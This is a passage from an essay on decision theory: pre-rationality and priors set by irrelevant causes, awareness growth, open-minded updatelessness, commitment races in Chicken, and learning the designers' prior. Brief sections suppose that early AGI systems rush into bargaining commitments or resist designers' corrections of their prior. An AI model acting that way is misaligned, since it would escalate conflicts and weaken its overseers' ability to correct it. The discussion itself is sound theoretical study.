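The argument treats beliefs differently from values. Morris (1995) asks why economists have accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory of expected utility derives both separately for each decision-maker. Wei Dai, who reviewed Hanson's paper on LessWrong, thought that if the reasoning works for probabilities, it should also make everybody's utilities the same, which seems absurd. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson accepts that one can rescale probabilities and utilities together without changing any decision, but replies that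 calling an event unlikely means something different from caring less about its outcomes. This reply fails if a prior measures how much an agent cares about different worlds, as Wei Dai was inclined to think. In that case, an agent that learned its prior was set by a coin would have no more reason to change it than a person has to stop liking chocolate after learning that the taste is genetic.

### What pre-rationality asks of an agent with a bad designer

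Hanson's condition applies even to priors that the agent would consider foolish. Suppose an agent gives its lottery ticket a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and knows that its designer nearly mistyped this prior as 0.9. To satisfy the condition, the agent must believe that if the designer had made the mistake, the ticket would have had a 90% chance of winning. A sensible agent would say instead that its prior would have been wrong.

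Wei Dai concluded that pre-rationality requires an agent to believe that a rational process created it. Hanson said he didn't see much of a connection, and that the point was to take account of information about how you came to exist. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski suggests that Hanson is telling people to correct for inherited optimism rather than treat it as rational. On this reading, people who learn about the genetics should move towards the average of their species, and can then regard whatever else shaped their beliefs as reasonable.

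Demski thinks something is wrong with a robot that keeps a prior set by a coin flip, "even if no laws of probability are violated". But he agrees with Wei Dai that Hanson doesn't explain how such a robot should improve. If our copper agent treats the coin as irrelevant and expects copper with a probability of 0.8 whichever way it lands, its pre-prior agrees with its actual prior, so consulting the pre-prior just gives it 0.8 again. The condition fails only in the case where the coin landed tails.

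Hanson replied that nobody should expect a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point, and that he was only adding one constraint to a list. Demski thought this was fair for a first paper, and compared it to John Nash's work on games. Nash defined an equilibrium without explaining how players would reach it, and later work found that they often have great difficulty doing so. If nobody can work out how an agent would become pre-rational, Demski would eventually count that as evidence against the constraint.

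He also questioned why an agent should care about violating a rule stated in terms of beliefs it doesn't have. An actual agent has no pre-prior, because theorists invent pre-priors to state the rule.

Readers of Demski's post also argued about whether moving to the average would help. One imagined that everybody sets their prior for each of many claims by rolling a die at birth and dividing the result by ten, which makes the average prior 0.35. This reader saw no reason to switch to it, since an average of worthless numbers is still worthless. Another replied that switching reduces the expected squared error, because it removes random variation and leaves any bias unchanged. Demski accepted that averaging is better than doing nothing, but thought a Bayesian update would be better still.

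The copper example shows how much averaging can help. Let the penalty for stating a probability x of copper be (1 − x)² if there is copper and x² if there isn't.

| | Penalty if there is copper | Penalty if there is no copper |
|---|---|---|
| Agent states 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Agent states 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Average over the coin toss | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Agent states 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A designer who faces this penalty does better on average by writing in 0.5 than by tossing the coin, whether or not there is copper, so the argument doesn't depend on any opinion about the valley.

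The agent can't use the argument so easily, because it already knows that the coin landed heads. By its own prior, it expects a penalty of 0.16 for stating 0.8 and 0.25 for stating 0.5. One idea from LessWrong was to treat the case like counterfactual mugging and have the agent bargain with the version of itself that would have existed on tails. If each version moves to 0.5 only if the other would, and each cares equally about both results of the toss, then both prefer the bargain, because it lowers their average expected penalty from 0.34 to 0.25. But the bargain doesn't always appeal to both versions. In the decision about digging, if each version keeps its own prior, the heads version digs and the tails version doesn't, and the heads version expects an average of 2.5 over the two results of the toss. If both moved to 0.5, neither would dig and the heads version would expect an average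 of 0, so it refuses the bargain.

### Whether an agent can step outside its prior

In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that you were born with a prior that gives you a 90% chance of winning the lottery. If somebody told you that the true chance was one in a hundred million, you would think that person badly mistaken, just as people with ordinary priors would think you were. Buying a ticket wouldn't settle the argument, because each side would interpret the result using its own prior.

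Jaynes advised people always to write the probability of A given their background information, never the probability of A alone. Yudkowsky adds that one can't then remove the background information and ask how probable it was to begin with, because answering would require another prior. He sees nothing wrong with judging other possible minds by our own beliefs, since we have nothing else to judge them by. He grants that some priors are better than ours, in that they give more probability to what actually happens, but we don't know in advance which ones they are.

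This creates a difficulty for Hanson, because a pre-prior is itself a set of probabilities. If a prior has to come from a sound process, the pre-prior presumably does too, and so on without end. According to Demski, Yudkowsky thinks justification has to stop somewhere, so finding a bias in the process that produced your prior isn't automatically a reason to give the prior up.

The reply is convincing against anyone who wants an agent to judge its prior from no standpoint at all, but less convincing as a defence of the 0.8. The agent has other beliefs, including that coins don't respond to copper and that half of similar valleys contain it, and it can use these to criticize one suspicious number without abandoning its whole prior. In a similar example from Hanson's later post, you learn that somebody stuck a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior. You would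 probably want to reverse the change. You would still have most of your old beliefs, and perhaps a memory of what you thought before. An agent whose entire prior came from a random process has no comparable earlier beliefs to return to.

The designer, though, can judge the agent's prior from outside it. By the designer's probabilities, digging loses 2.5 on average. By the agent's, it gains 5 on average, which the agent would give up by agreeing to use 0.5 instead of 0.8. The designer therefore can't rely on the agent to welcome a correction, and has reason to provide for one before the agent runs.

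### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with human beliefs. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless case in which he believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps to cause the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, the survey explains why the copper agent started at 0.8 and is also evidence of copper, whereas the coin explains the 0.8 but gives no reason for it.

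Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that his contemporaries at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true because of their meaning and statements true because of how the world is, while those at Harvard tended to reject it despite knowing the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

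Nearly every belief has some irrelevant cause, so people can't abandon every belief that has one. Vavova argues that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. An independent reason doesn't rely on the belief or on the evidence and arguments for it. In one of her cases, you take part in an experiment, read some data and conclude that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that they had subliminally primed half the participants to reach that conclusion. You can't dismiss this by saying that pet therapy does work, so you must have been lucky. You have learned that there is about a 50% chance that something distorted your judgement, which is a much stronger reason for doubt than knowing that distortion is possible.

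The same reasoning applies to an agent that learns its designer was equally likely to have used the survey or the coin. If the designer used the survey, the probability of copper is 0.8. If the designer used the coin, the probability is 0.5, based on the proportion of similar valleys with copper. The agent should therefore assign copper a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

White argues that worries like Cohen's are really about disagreement with other intelligent people. Vavova replies that disagreement and irrelevant influences are different kinds of evidence of error, and that either can occur without the other. The copper example favours her view. The designer builds only one agent, so nobody actually holds the opposing opinion, but the 0.8 still came from a process that had nothing to do with copper.

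Vavova's principle is harder to apply to a first prior. Some philosophers hold that two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they start with different prior probabilities. If they are right, Cohen could say that he would have been rational either way. Vavova answers that Cohen might still have violated his own standards, for example through bias or poor memory, and that learning about an irrelevant influence can be evidence of this. But the copper agent hasn't violated its own standards, since the coin helped to set them. Vavova also thinks only an extreme version of the view, on which any starting point is acceptable, would rule out the worry that the standards themselves are irrational. A subjective Bayesian who accepts every coherent prior comes close to that version and would find nothing wrong with the agent's 0.8.

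The requirement of independence also causes trouble. The agent can set aside its opinion about this valley and still use what it knows about coins and other valleys, but if the coin had chosen its whole prior, setting that aside would leave nothing to reason with. Vavova acknowledges that it isn't obvious how to describe formally what it means to set an opinion aside, and she requires people to revise only as far as they can.

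### Building beliefs about origins into the prior

An example from Demski suggests what a designer could do. Cosmic rays occasionally strike a robot's memory and change its probabilities. The designer can't prevent this completely, but can write the robot's beliefs so that it repairs them when it finds evidence that a ray has altered them, unless the damage is too severe.

The copper agent could treat its 0.8 in the same way, as a reading from an instrument that might be faulty. Suppose the designer gives the agent a 90% probability that the stored number came from the survey and a 10% probability that it came from a coin. If the agent finds a stored 0.8, it gives copper a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. If it later reads that the designer used the survey, it raises this probability to 0.8, and if it reads that the designer used the coin, it lowers it to 0.5. Both changes are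 ordinary conditionalization. An updateless agent would follow the same policy as long as the result in each world depended only on what the agent did in that world.

With this design, the agent's real prior is the larger set of probabilities that includes beliefs about where the stored number came from. The agent therefore has something like a pre-prior of its own, and Demski's doubt about rules stated in terms of imaginary beliefs no longer applies. But the correction works only for origins that the designer thought to include. The larger prior has an origin too, and if the designer chose the 90% by tossing another coin, the agent could ask the same question about that number.

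## A commitment made before a possibility was thought of

The copper agent can correct its stored number only for faults that its designer thought of. An agent that runs for a long time will come across possibilities that neither it nor its designer had considered. If it is updateless, it may already have committed to a policy that does not account for them.

Philosophers use the term awareness growth for coming to conceive of a possibility one had not thought of before. Discovering halfway through a board game that a rule exists is awareness growth, whereas learning which version of a known rule applies resolves an uncertainty. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that would have changed the commitment it made at the start.

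### Why an agent might commit too early

An agent could reduce the problem by thinking longer before it commits. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that might not want to wait. They care only about the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how their options arose. Unless such an agent worries enough about its reputation, it gives in to any credible threat, including threats that others make only because it gives in.

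The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose a driver gets 0 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −10 in a crash. *The Commitment Races problem* says that the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. The other driver must then choose between −1 and −10, and swerves.

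Both drivers can reason this way. Let r be the probability that the other driver has already thrown out their wheel. Throwing out your own then has an expected payoff of −10r. If you wait, the other driver will probably commit first, and you will swerve and get −1. So committing at once looks better whenever r is below 10%. If both drivers put r at 5%, each will expect to lose 0.5 by committing, so both will commit and lose 10.

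More thought might have shown both drivers that the risk was higher, but each was afraid of losing the game while thinking. Macé and colleagues worry that early AGI systems, the first AIs with roughly the full range of human abilities, will hurry into updateless policies for the same reason. Such a system might, for example, commit to a bargaining position before it has thought of the other side's idea of fairness.

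### Alice and the crazy predictor

In Macé and colleagues' version of Chicken, Alice plays against a predictor that knows her whole policy and moves first. She sees its move before making her own. An updateful Alice would swerve on seeing the predictor dare, to avoid a crash, so the predictor dares and she gets −1. An updateless Alice commits to daring whatever happens. The predictor swerves in response to that policy, so she gets 0 and expects that she will never have to crash.

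There may also be a "crazy" predictor, which dares whatever Alice's policy is. This includes a predictor that dares by mistake, or because it wrongly expects Alice to swerve. In more realistic bargaining, the equivalent might be a sensible agent that has already committed itself to some principle of fairness.

If c is the prior probability of a crazy predictor, a policy of always daring is worth −10c, and a policy of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1. Swerving is better if c is above 1/10.

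| Alice's plan if the predictor dares | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Value if she has never thought of crazy predictors | Value if c is 5% | Value if c is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to Alice. She commits to daring and then sees the predictor dare, which she thought could not happen. At this point she thinks of the crazy predictor. (She might instead suspect that her eyes are deceiving her, but Macé and colleagues set that aside.)

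A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its plan, so a closed-minded Alice dares. This keeps her consistent, but she crashes if the predictor is crazy. Sometimes a closed-minded agent can't follow its plan, for instance if the rule it has just discovered forbids the move it planned.

An open-minded agent forms a new prior by asking what probabilities it should have assigned at the start to all the possibilities it can now think of. It then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior, choosing only among policies consistent with what it has already done. Macé and colleagues call this ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness. If Alice thinks she should have treated the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, c is 50%, so daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she thinks c should have been 5%, daring is worth −0.5 and she keeps to her original plan.

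### How writing a new prior differs from updating

Alice couldn't have reached either of these numbers by conditionalization. Her old prior didn't include the possibility of a crazy predictor, and conditionalization can't add it. Since she planned to dare in any case, she also assigned zero probability to seeing the predictor dare.

The two methods also give different results once Alice has the new prior. Suppose she decides that c should have been 5%. If she updated, she would conclude that the predictor must be crazy, since a normal one would have swerved against someone with her policy, and she would swerve. An open-minded updateless Alice can reach the same conclusion with the same certainty, but she chooses her policy using the 5%, so she dares and loses 10 to a predictor she knows is crazy. If c is 50%, the updateless Alice swerves because of what she thinks she should have believed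 before the game. Seeing the predictor dare matters only because it made her think of the possibility.

So open-mindedness preserves most of updatelessness. An open-minded agent would still pay Omega after a fair coin lands tails, because it was aware from the start that the coin could land either way.

### What probability should the new possibility get?

Alice's decision depends entirely on whether c is above or below 10%, and Macé and colleagues deliberately leave open how she should set it. The best-known rule for awareness growth, mentioned at the beginning, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. Economists and philosophers call it reverse Bayesianism, and its standard form comes from work by Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø in 2013. If an agent gives two theories probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then thinks of a third and gives it 0.2, it splits the remaining 0.8 between the first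 two in the same proportion, so they get 0.48 and 0.32.

The agent still has to work out the 0.2 for itself. The rule doesn't help Alice, because she began with only one kind of predictor. She has no ratio to preserve, so any value of c would satisfy the rule.

Even the part about ratios may be wrong. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, describes a counterexample by Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, who rents his flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is either Bob or the landlord, with probability 1/2 each. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so the probability that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that Bob may share the flat with another tenant. If you keep the old ratios, "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally probable, so the other tenant gets probability zero, although you have just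 realized that they might be the singer. If you instead give each of the three people 1/3, "a tenant" becomes twice as probable as "the landlord", when before they were equal.

Pettigrew also has a counterexample to a version of the rule restricted to the most specific possibilities in the original list, which would exclude "a tenant". In the example, you know nothing about Jan's politics and give 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. It seems reasonable to start again with 1/4 for each of the four positions, which raises the probability that Jan is some kind of liberal to 1/2 and lowers the probability of "conservative" to 1/4. A critic might object that ordoliberalism is only a subcategory and shouldn't count as much as conservatism. Pettigrew replies that political categories are partly the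 result of politics, since a movement can benefit when people treat its position as a major one. Whether a position is classed as a category or a subcategory is therefore, on this view, not a guide to how many people hold it.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save reverse Bayesianism by splitting belief revision into two stages. The agent first works out which of its new propositions correspond to its old ones, and only then assigns probabilities. In the shower example, one could argue that "a tenant is singing" used to amount to "Bob is singing", and that the ratio to preserve is between the probabilities that Bob is singing and that the landlord is. Roussos lets the agent decide how to match the propositions, but recommends that it disturb its earlier reasoning as little as possible. This may well deal with cases like Mahtani's, but it still doesn't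 settle what probability the new possibility should get.

Pettigrew also takes a more systematic approach, asking what each of six arguments for conditionalization implies when an agent's awareness grows and it learns nothing else.

Two of the arguments are based on the expected value of a plan for revising beliefs, calculated with the old probabilities. They give no guidance here, because those probabilities don't cover the ways an agent might become aware of new possibilities. An agent can't prepare for a particular possibility before thinking of it.

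Another two require the old probability to be a weighted average of the probabilities the agent might move to. This permits strange plans. Someone who gives 1/2 to Jan being on the left could plan to drop to 5/12 on learning that there are two kinds of left-winger and rise to 7/12 on learning that there are two kinds of right-winger, since the average is still 1/2. And whatever change an agent has made, one can always make up another that would have balanced it.

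The last two arguments are stricter, and would keep "liberal" at 1/3 however many kinds of liberal there turn out to be. But they apply only when a new distinction divides an old possibility, so they too impose no constraint when the agent, like Alice, thinks of something outside its original list. Pettigrew adds that these arguments assume the agent still accepts its old probabilities. Awareness growth often leads people to abandon their old probabilities, he notes, typically because they realize they would have started with different ones.

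An agent has a reason to change its old probabilities when its list of possibilities turns out to be incomplete. Someone who gives probability 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative will pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each view, that return £3 if Jan holds that view. They break even if Jan holds one of these views and lose £3 if Jan is a leftist, so they can never come out ahead. This shows that the three probabilities should sum to less than 1, but not how much less.

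Pettigrew suggests that, after such a shock, a person might set fresh starting probabilities over the larger set of possibilities and then condition them on all their evidence. An open-minded updateless agent does nearly the same, but without the conditioning. Its new starting probabilities matter more, because no evidence will later correct them in decisions where worlds are linked.

Stricter objective Bayesians aren't troubled by any of this, because they think each body of evidence permits only one set of probabilities. A designer who agreed could have the agent reapply a rule such as maximum entropy whenever the list grows, without consulting its old numbers. A universal prior would even give the crazy predictor some weight from the start, because a short program can produce such a predictor, though the amount would depend on the reference machine. Macé and colleagues think a general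 procedure for setting priors could be a useful starting point, but expect that it would often need too much computation.

### Reconstructing the original prior

One reader of the open-minded proposal compared it with an idea in Meacham's paper on binding. As the reader recalled it, the agent estimates what its initial probabilities were and follows the plan that is best according to them, whether or not it ever made a commitment.

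Suppose Alice had thought of crazy predictors at the start but can't remember how likely she considered them. If she now thinks it equally probable that her original c was 5% or 25%, she could use the average, 15%. Daring is then worth −1.5, and she swerves. An artificial agent wouldn't need this estimate if its designer kept a copy of the original numbers.

But if the possibility had never occurred to Alice, there is no original number to estimate. We can cover this case by reading "initial probabilities" as those the agent would have had, or should have had, if it had been aware of more. A stored copy can't supply these, because they depend on what else we imagine changing about the agent along with its awareness.

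Another reader found reconstructing a prior "fishy". It seems to require the agent to remove everything it has learned from observation while keeping everything it has learned by reasoning, and the line between the two may not be clear. For example, Alice might estimate c by thinking about how evolution would shape the minds of the agents she bargains with, which could count as reasoning or as experience of how evolution works. If she has to forget what she knows about evolution, she may have nothing left to base the estimate on. If she may keep it, we need a reason why she must forget that the predictor dared.

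The same reader argued that the trouble would return even with a clear line, because agents also change their starting probabilities when they reason further, and other agents can exploit this. A defender of the proposal replied that any theory that needs prior probabilities for mathematics has this problem. That is true, as the bet on a digit of pi showed, but the reply does little to help a designer who has to choose a theory.

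### Whether permission to revise invites exploitation

Alice commits to daring so that the predictor will swerve, but the commitment may lose its force if she is willing to reconsider. Suppose the predictor is normal and foresees that Alice will set c at 50% once she thinks of crazy predictors. It dares, she thinks of the crazy predictor and swerves, and the normal predictor wins by pretending to be crazy. It would have swerved if Alice had been closed-minded.

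Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this way if an opponent does best by making the agent aware of something, and the policy the agent then adopts does worse against that opponent than its old policy would have. Against the normal predictor, Alice's old policy is worth 0 and her new one −1.

Macé and colleagues also define unexploitable open-minded updatelessness, under which the agent revises its policy as before unless doing so would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to a policy it accepted before its awareness grew. In this game, an Alice who follows this rule always dares. The rule changes what she does only if c is above 10%, when her new prior favours swerving. With c at 50%, she avoids losing 1 to the normal predictor but loses an extra 9 to the crazy one, so she is worse off by 4 on average. Macé and colleagues therefore prefer the version that is sometimes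 exploitable.

One reader objected that a commitment loses its value if the agent has any way to take it back, just as a driver in a game of chicken won't scare the other into swerving if he can refit his steering wheel. Another reader imagined an opponent that makes a threat an open-minded agent has never thought of. The agent adds the threat to its prior, concludes that it should always have planned to give in, and gives in. The reader asked how that is better than ordinary exploitation.

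The defence was that an agent that had thought of everything from the start would also have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited it too. On this view, others have an incentive to make the agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know anyway.

This answer is inadequate because becoming aware of one more possibility doesn't always bring the agent closer to what it would believe if it were aware of them all. Suppose there are 20 kinds of predictor, of which 19 swerve if they expect Alice to dare and one is crazy, and Alice treats all the kinds she can think of as equally likely. If she thought of all 20, c would be 5% and she would dare. If she has thought of only one of those 19 and the crazy one, c is 50% and she swerves. So an opponent that can choose which possibility Alice thinks of next can change her decision without telling her anything false. She could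 protect herself by asking how many other possibilities she may have missed and why this one came to mind, but that requires a better method of setting priors than counting the possibilities on her list.

### Early commitments and poor priors

Open-mindedness corrects a prior that leaves out a possibility, but not one that includes every possibility and assigns the wrong probabilities. Suppose 30% of predictors are crazy. If Alice thought of crazy predictors at the start and set c at 1%, she never experiences awareness growth, so she keeps daring and loses 3 per game on average. If she hadn't thought of them at the start, and sets c at 50% when she does, she loses only 1. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that early AGI systems may have arbitrary priors. They would like agents to be able to reconsider their commitments when they discover better principles for choosing a prior, but leave this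 to later work.

Martín Soto raised the earlier objection that updateless agents can get stuck with a bad prior and fail to coordinate. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he traces this failure to a trade-off. An agent that lets its acts depend on what it learns can respond better to its situation, but others may exploit the dependence. In Chicken, if Alice's act depends on the predictor's move, she avoids crashing into the crazy predictor but invites the normal one to dare. Soto argues that no rule can tell every agent, whatever its beliefs, when to allow such dependence, so each has to decide by its own prior, before it has learned much about the others.

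Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound like updatelessness to him. An updateless agent needs to avoid information only if somebody punishes it for being informed, because it reacts to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said he had exaggerated in describing such agents as scared to learn. His objection is that the earlier self has to decide which information should affect the agent's acts, and may decide badly.

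Another reader doubted that updateless agents could race. The reader argued that when such an agent calculates its decision, it only discovers what it was always going to do, so it makes no difference which agent finishes first. Soto answered that an agent doesn't know its own decision until it has finished calculating. Until then, it may believe that being aggressive makes the other agent more likely to back down and that more thinking would weaken its own position, which gives it a reason to stop thinking.

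A more practical suggestion was to remove the incentive to bully. Suppose both drivers in ordinary Chicken could toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each. If one refuses and commits to going straight, the other can respond by also going straight with a small probability q. The bully then expects −10q, which is worse than the coin toss if q is above 5%. At 5%, this response lowers the other driver's own expected result from −1 to −1.45. That loss may be worthwhile against a bully that foresees the response, but it achieves nothing against a driver that would have gone straight regardless. Soto also asked why the bully should accept the coin toss as fair. It might have its own idea of fairness and punish drivers who don't share it, and whether to expect this again depends on the prior.

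Even very intelligent agents might not find a way around this problem. Soto points out that more intelligence makes some tasks easier, such as beating a human at Go, but not others, such as beating a copy of yourself. Bargaining could be more like playing the copy, because smarter agents are better at both cooperating and tricking each other. He thinks it highly probable that almost all deliberation is mostly safe, and that the beliefs needed to start a race would be strange. But he worries that an AGI might still have such beliefs early on, when it makes its first commitments.

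One defence of open-mindedness distinguishes between specific and unspecific fears. If the agent knows of a particular way in which staying open-minded could harm it, and gives this enough weight, then under the theory it can be right to stop revising its policy. If it knows of none, it has no good basis for expecting harm and may as well stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues write that an agent might want to become closed-minded if open-mindedness takes too much computation, if it expects open-mindedness to lead to beliefs or values it doesn't now endorse, or if others treat closed-minded agents better, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to predict. An agent in a commitment race could easily believe that the third condition holds. A designer who lets the agent revise its prior therefore also has to decide whether the agent may give up that permission.

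## An agent that must learn which prior its designers hold

An open-minded agent rewrites its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. It might also need to rewrite a prior that covers every possibility but isn't the one its designers meant to give it. Designers who want an agent to use their own prior can't write it down, because nobody knows what probability they would give to each possible world. In 2024 Abram Demski argued that the agent therefore has to learn which prior is right, and that ordinary UDT can prevent it from learning.

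### The same coin toss every week

Demski starts from counterfactual mugging. The coin lands tails, Omega asks for $100, and you pay. A week later Omega comes back and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. It says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, it would have brought you $10,000 each week it predicted you would pay on tails.

Each payment is worth $4,950 according to the prior, just as the first was. Demski assumes that you can afford the payments, that every dollar is worth the same, and that later weeks count slightly less, which keeps the totals finite. An updateless agent therefore keeps paying forever. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world it has known from the start isn't the actual one. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish by then, and more so if Omega used a digit of pi.

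Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with paying every week. Another reader added up the payments over fifty years and still liked the bet. With weekly visits, the agent would pay about $260,000 on tails and collect about $26 million on heads. Someone else pointed out that this is much like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a regular payment. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition, and thought his next example worked better.

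### Rewards in a world the agent isn't in

People who say that UDT pays Omega usually assume the agent's prior matches the problem, with half the weight on heads, half on tails and none on anything else. A real agent would have started with a much broader prior and learned from experience that it was facing Omega. It would pay only if nothing else in that prior outweighed Omega's offer.

Suppose the prior assigns a probability of 0.5 to Earth and 0.5 to "Lizard World", where lizards reward agents for having the policy an updateful agent would follow. The agent has conclusive evidence that it is on Earth. If the lizards' reward is worth R, a policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × R, so the agent refuses whenever R is above $4,950. If Lizard World had a prior probability of only 0.1%, R would have to be above about $4.95 million for the agent to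 refuse, but the agent would still use that 0.1% to compare policies, whatever it saw on Earth.

Designers have good reason to choose a broad prior, since an agent can't learn that it is in a world to which it gave no weight. But a broad prior, such as the universal prior, is likely to include many worlds that reward the agent for behaving oddly in other worlds. Demski therefore thinks that this breadth, which should allow an agent to learn, may stop an updateless agent from acting on what it learns.

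Wei Dai asked whether UDT was any worse off here than other theories. An ordinary Bayesian might start out fairly sure that a god who never otherwise intervenes rewards people after death for not eating apples, and then avoid apples for life. Demski answered that designers can deal with such hypotheses in an updateful agent. Evidence can make them less probable, a preference for simple hypotheses can make them improbable from the start, and designers can correct the agent's estimates of what its acts are worth. Evidence and correction don't change the weight an updateless agent gives to Lizard World. A preference for simplicity may not help much either, because a description of lizards that reward behaviour in many worlds doesn't have to single out Earth.

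The answer is less convincing against Wei Dai's own example. If the god does nothing until people die, they will see the same things during their lives whether or not it exists, so evidence can't make it less probable. An updateful designer would have to rely on simplicity or on corrections. Wei Dai suggested that a reasonable prior would give such gods little weight from the start, and he saw no reason why the same approach shouldn't work for the lizards.

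Another reader thought the odd worlds might cancel out, as one of Nesov's readers had said about No-mega. But if the rewards are large, the weights have to match closely for that to happen. Suppose the prior gives 1% to lizards that reward refusing and 0.9% to lizards that reward paying, with the rest on Earth. Omega's offer is worth 0.981 × $4,950, or about $4,856. If each reward is $1 million, the lizards add a net $1,000 in favour of refusing, and the agent pays. If each is $10 million, they add $10,000, and it refuses. Demski admitted he had overstated the problem, but he still expected many situations in which an agent with a carelessly chosen broad prior would respond more to worlds it isn't in than to its own.

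### What would count as learning

Demski proposes a condition that an updateless agent should perhaps meet. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, P₁ the result of updating P₀ on its first observation, P₂ the result of also updating on its second, and so on. The agent meets the condition if, for every n, there is a time after which it always makes the decisions UDT would make with Pₙ as its prior.

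The condition covers every decision after the relevant time and applies to every n, including 0, so the agent can't follow P₉ for a while and ignore the others. Late in its life, the agent must do what is best according to P₀, P₁ and P₂ all at once, so the differences between them must eventually stop affecting what it should do.

The weekly muggings show when this is possible. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, paying is always best under P₀. P₁₀ is updated on the first ten observations, but the later tosses are still uncertain, so paying remains best from then on. An agent that always pays therefore meets the condition. If Omega instead keeps using the first toss, paying is best under P₀ every week, but refusing is best under any prior updated on that toss. No agent can do both, so none meets the condition. To avoid such cases, a designer would have to choose a prior that limits how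 long the payoffs in one world can depend on what the agent does in another.

The designer could change the decision theory instead. In what Demski calls "eventual learning", the agent follows UDT at time t with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit but can lag behind t. For example, if f(t) is t/10 rounded down and the agent makes one observation a week, it uses its beliefs from week 3 in week 30. When Omega keeps using the first toss, this agent pays for nine weeks, takes the toss into account in the tenth, and stops. When Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent always pays, because it never takes a toss into account in the week it happens. It also eventually stops refusing Omega for the lizards' sake. If f(t) were equal to t, the agent would be updateful, so the designer has to decide how far f should lag.

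Demski has an imaginary Bayesian object to both approaches. By its original prior, the agent that stops paying in the tenth week gives up $4,950 a week from then on, so at the start it would prefer to rewrite itself to never stop. A designer who excludes lasting links between worlds needs some reason to think that no such links exist, because otherwise the designer is just giving the agent a false belief.

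Demski grants that reality might contain such links. He partly defends the restriction by comparing it to the usual assumption in studies of learning that the agent won't fall into a fatal trap. The real world has traps, but without such an assumption, exploring may never be rational. He also suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many links at a time.

Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires eventual learning. One of his readers thought that no general solution was possible, because an agent can lose by updating on what it learns but can stay wrong forever if it doesn't update. The reader recommended studying which updates are safe for humans in their actual environment. Demski replied that over many decisions an agent can get some of both benefits, for instance by paying a limited number of times. That is reasonable, though the agent would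 still need a rule for when to stop paying.

### Two candidates for the human prior

Suppose people know what they value and how to build a working UDT agent, and only need to choose its prior. If they make the prior too broad, the agent will sacrifice things they value for the sake of worlds they don't believe in. If they put too much information into it, the agent will refuse bargains they would have wanted it to accept, like a designer who already knows that Omega's coin landed tails. Demski's imaginary Bayesian therefore recommends giving the agent exactly their own prior.

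But suppose people have narrowed their prior down to two candidates, A and B, and can't tell which is theirs, though the AI could find out by studying their behavior. Suppose also that if A is theirs, B is so bad that even an AI using an equal mixture of the two would cause what they regard as a catastrophe. They would surely want the AI to find out which prior is theirs and discard the other.

Demski thinks people are in much the same position as this AI. They are still working out which prior to use, so they shouldn't simply follow UDT with their current best guess. He first describes this as uncertainty about what they believe, then decides it is closer to uncertainty about which beliefs they would endorse.

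The Bayesian objects that an agent has to trust its own beliefs, since by its own calculations no others would lead it to better decisions. Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Suppose Alice gives rain a 30% chance but knows that Bob has seen the forecast. She can consider Bob's probability more accurate than hers without knowing what it is:

P_Alice(rain | Bob's probability of rain is y) = y

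If Alice learns that Bob's probability is 80%, she moves to 80%. The Bayesian says this is ordinary updating and doesn't require a change of prior. Demski replies that Alice can update this way only if her beliefs already cover all the ways Bob's might turn out, which may be impossible if his are as complex as hers. An agent with limited computing power may need less computation to adopt new beliefs than to plan in advance for every set of beliefs it might come to trust.

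Wei Dai thought this problem belonged more to philosophy than to learning. He wasn't sure that priors are subjective, and he saw working out what they are and what they should contain as part of philosophy in general. Demski agreed that the two were close. The difference matters to a designer because an AI can learn what people believe by observing them, but it can't work out what they should believe from observation alone. If Wei Dai is right, the AI must either be good at philosophy or wait for people who are good at it to work out the answer.

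### Puppies and rainbows

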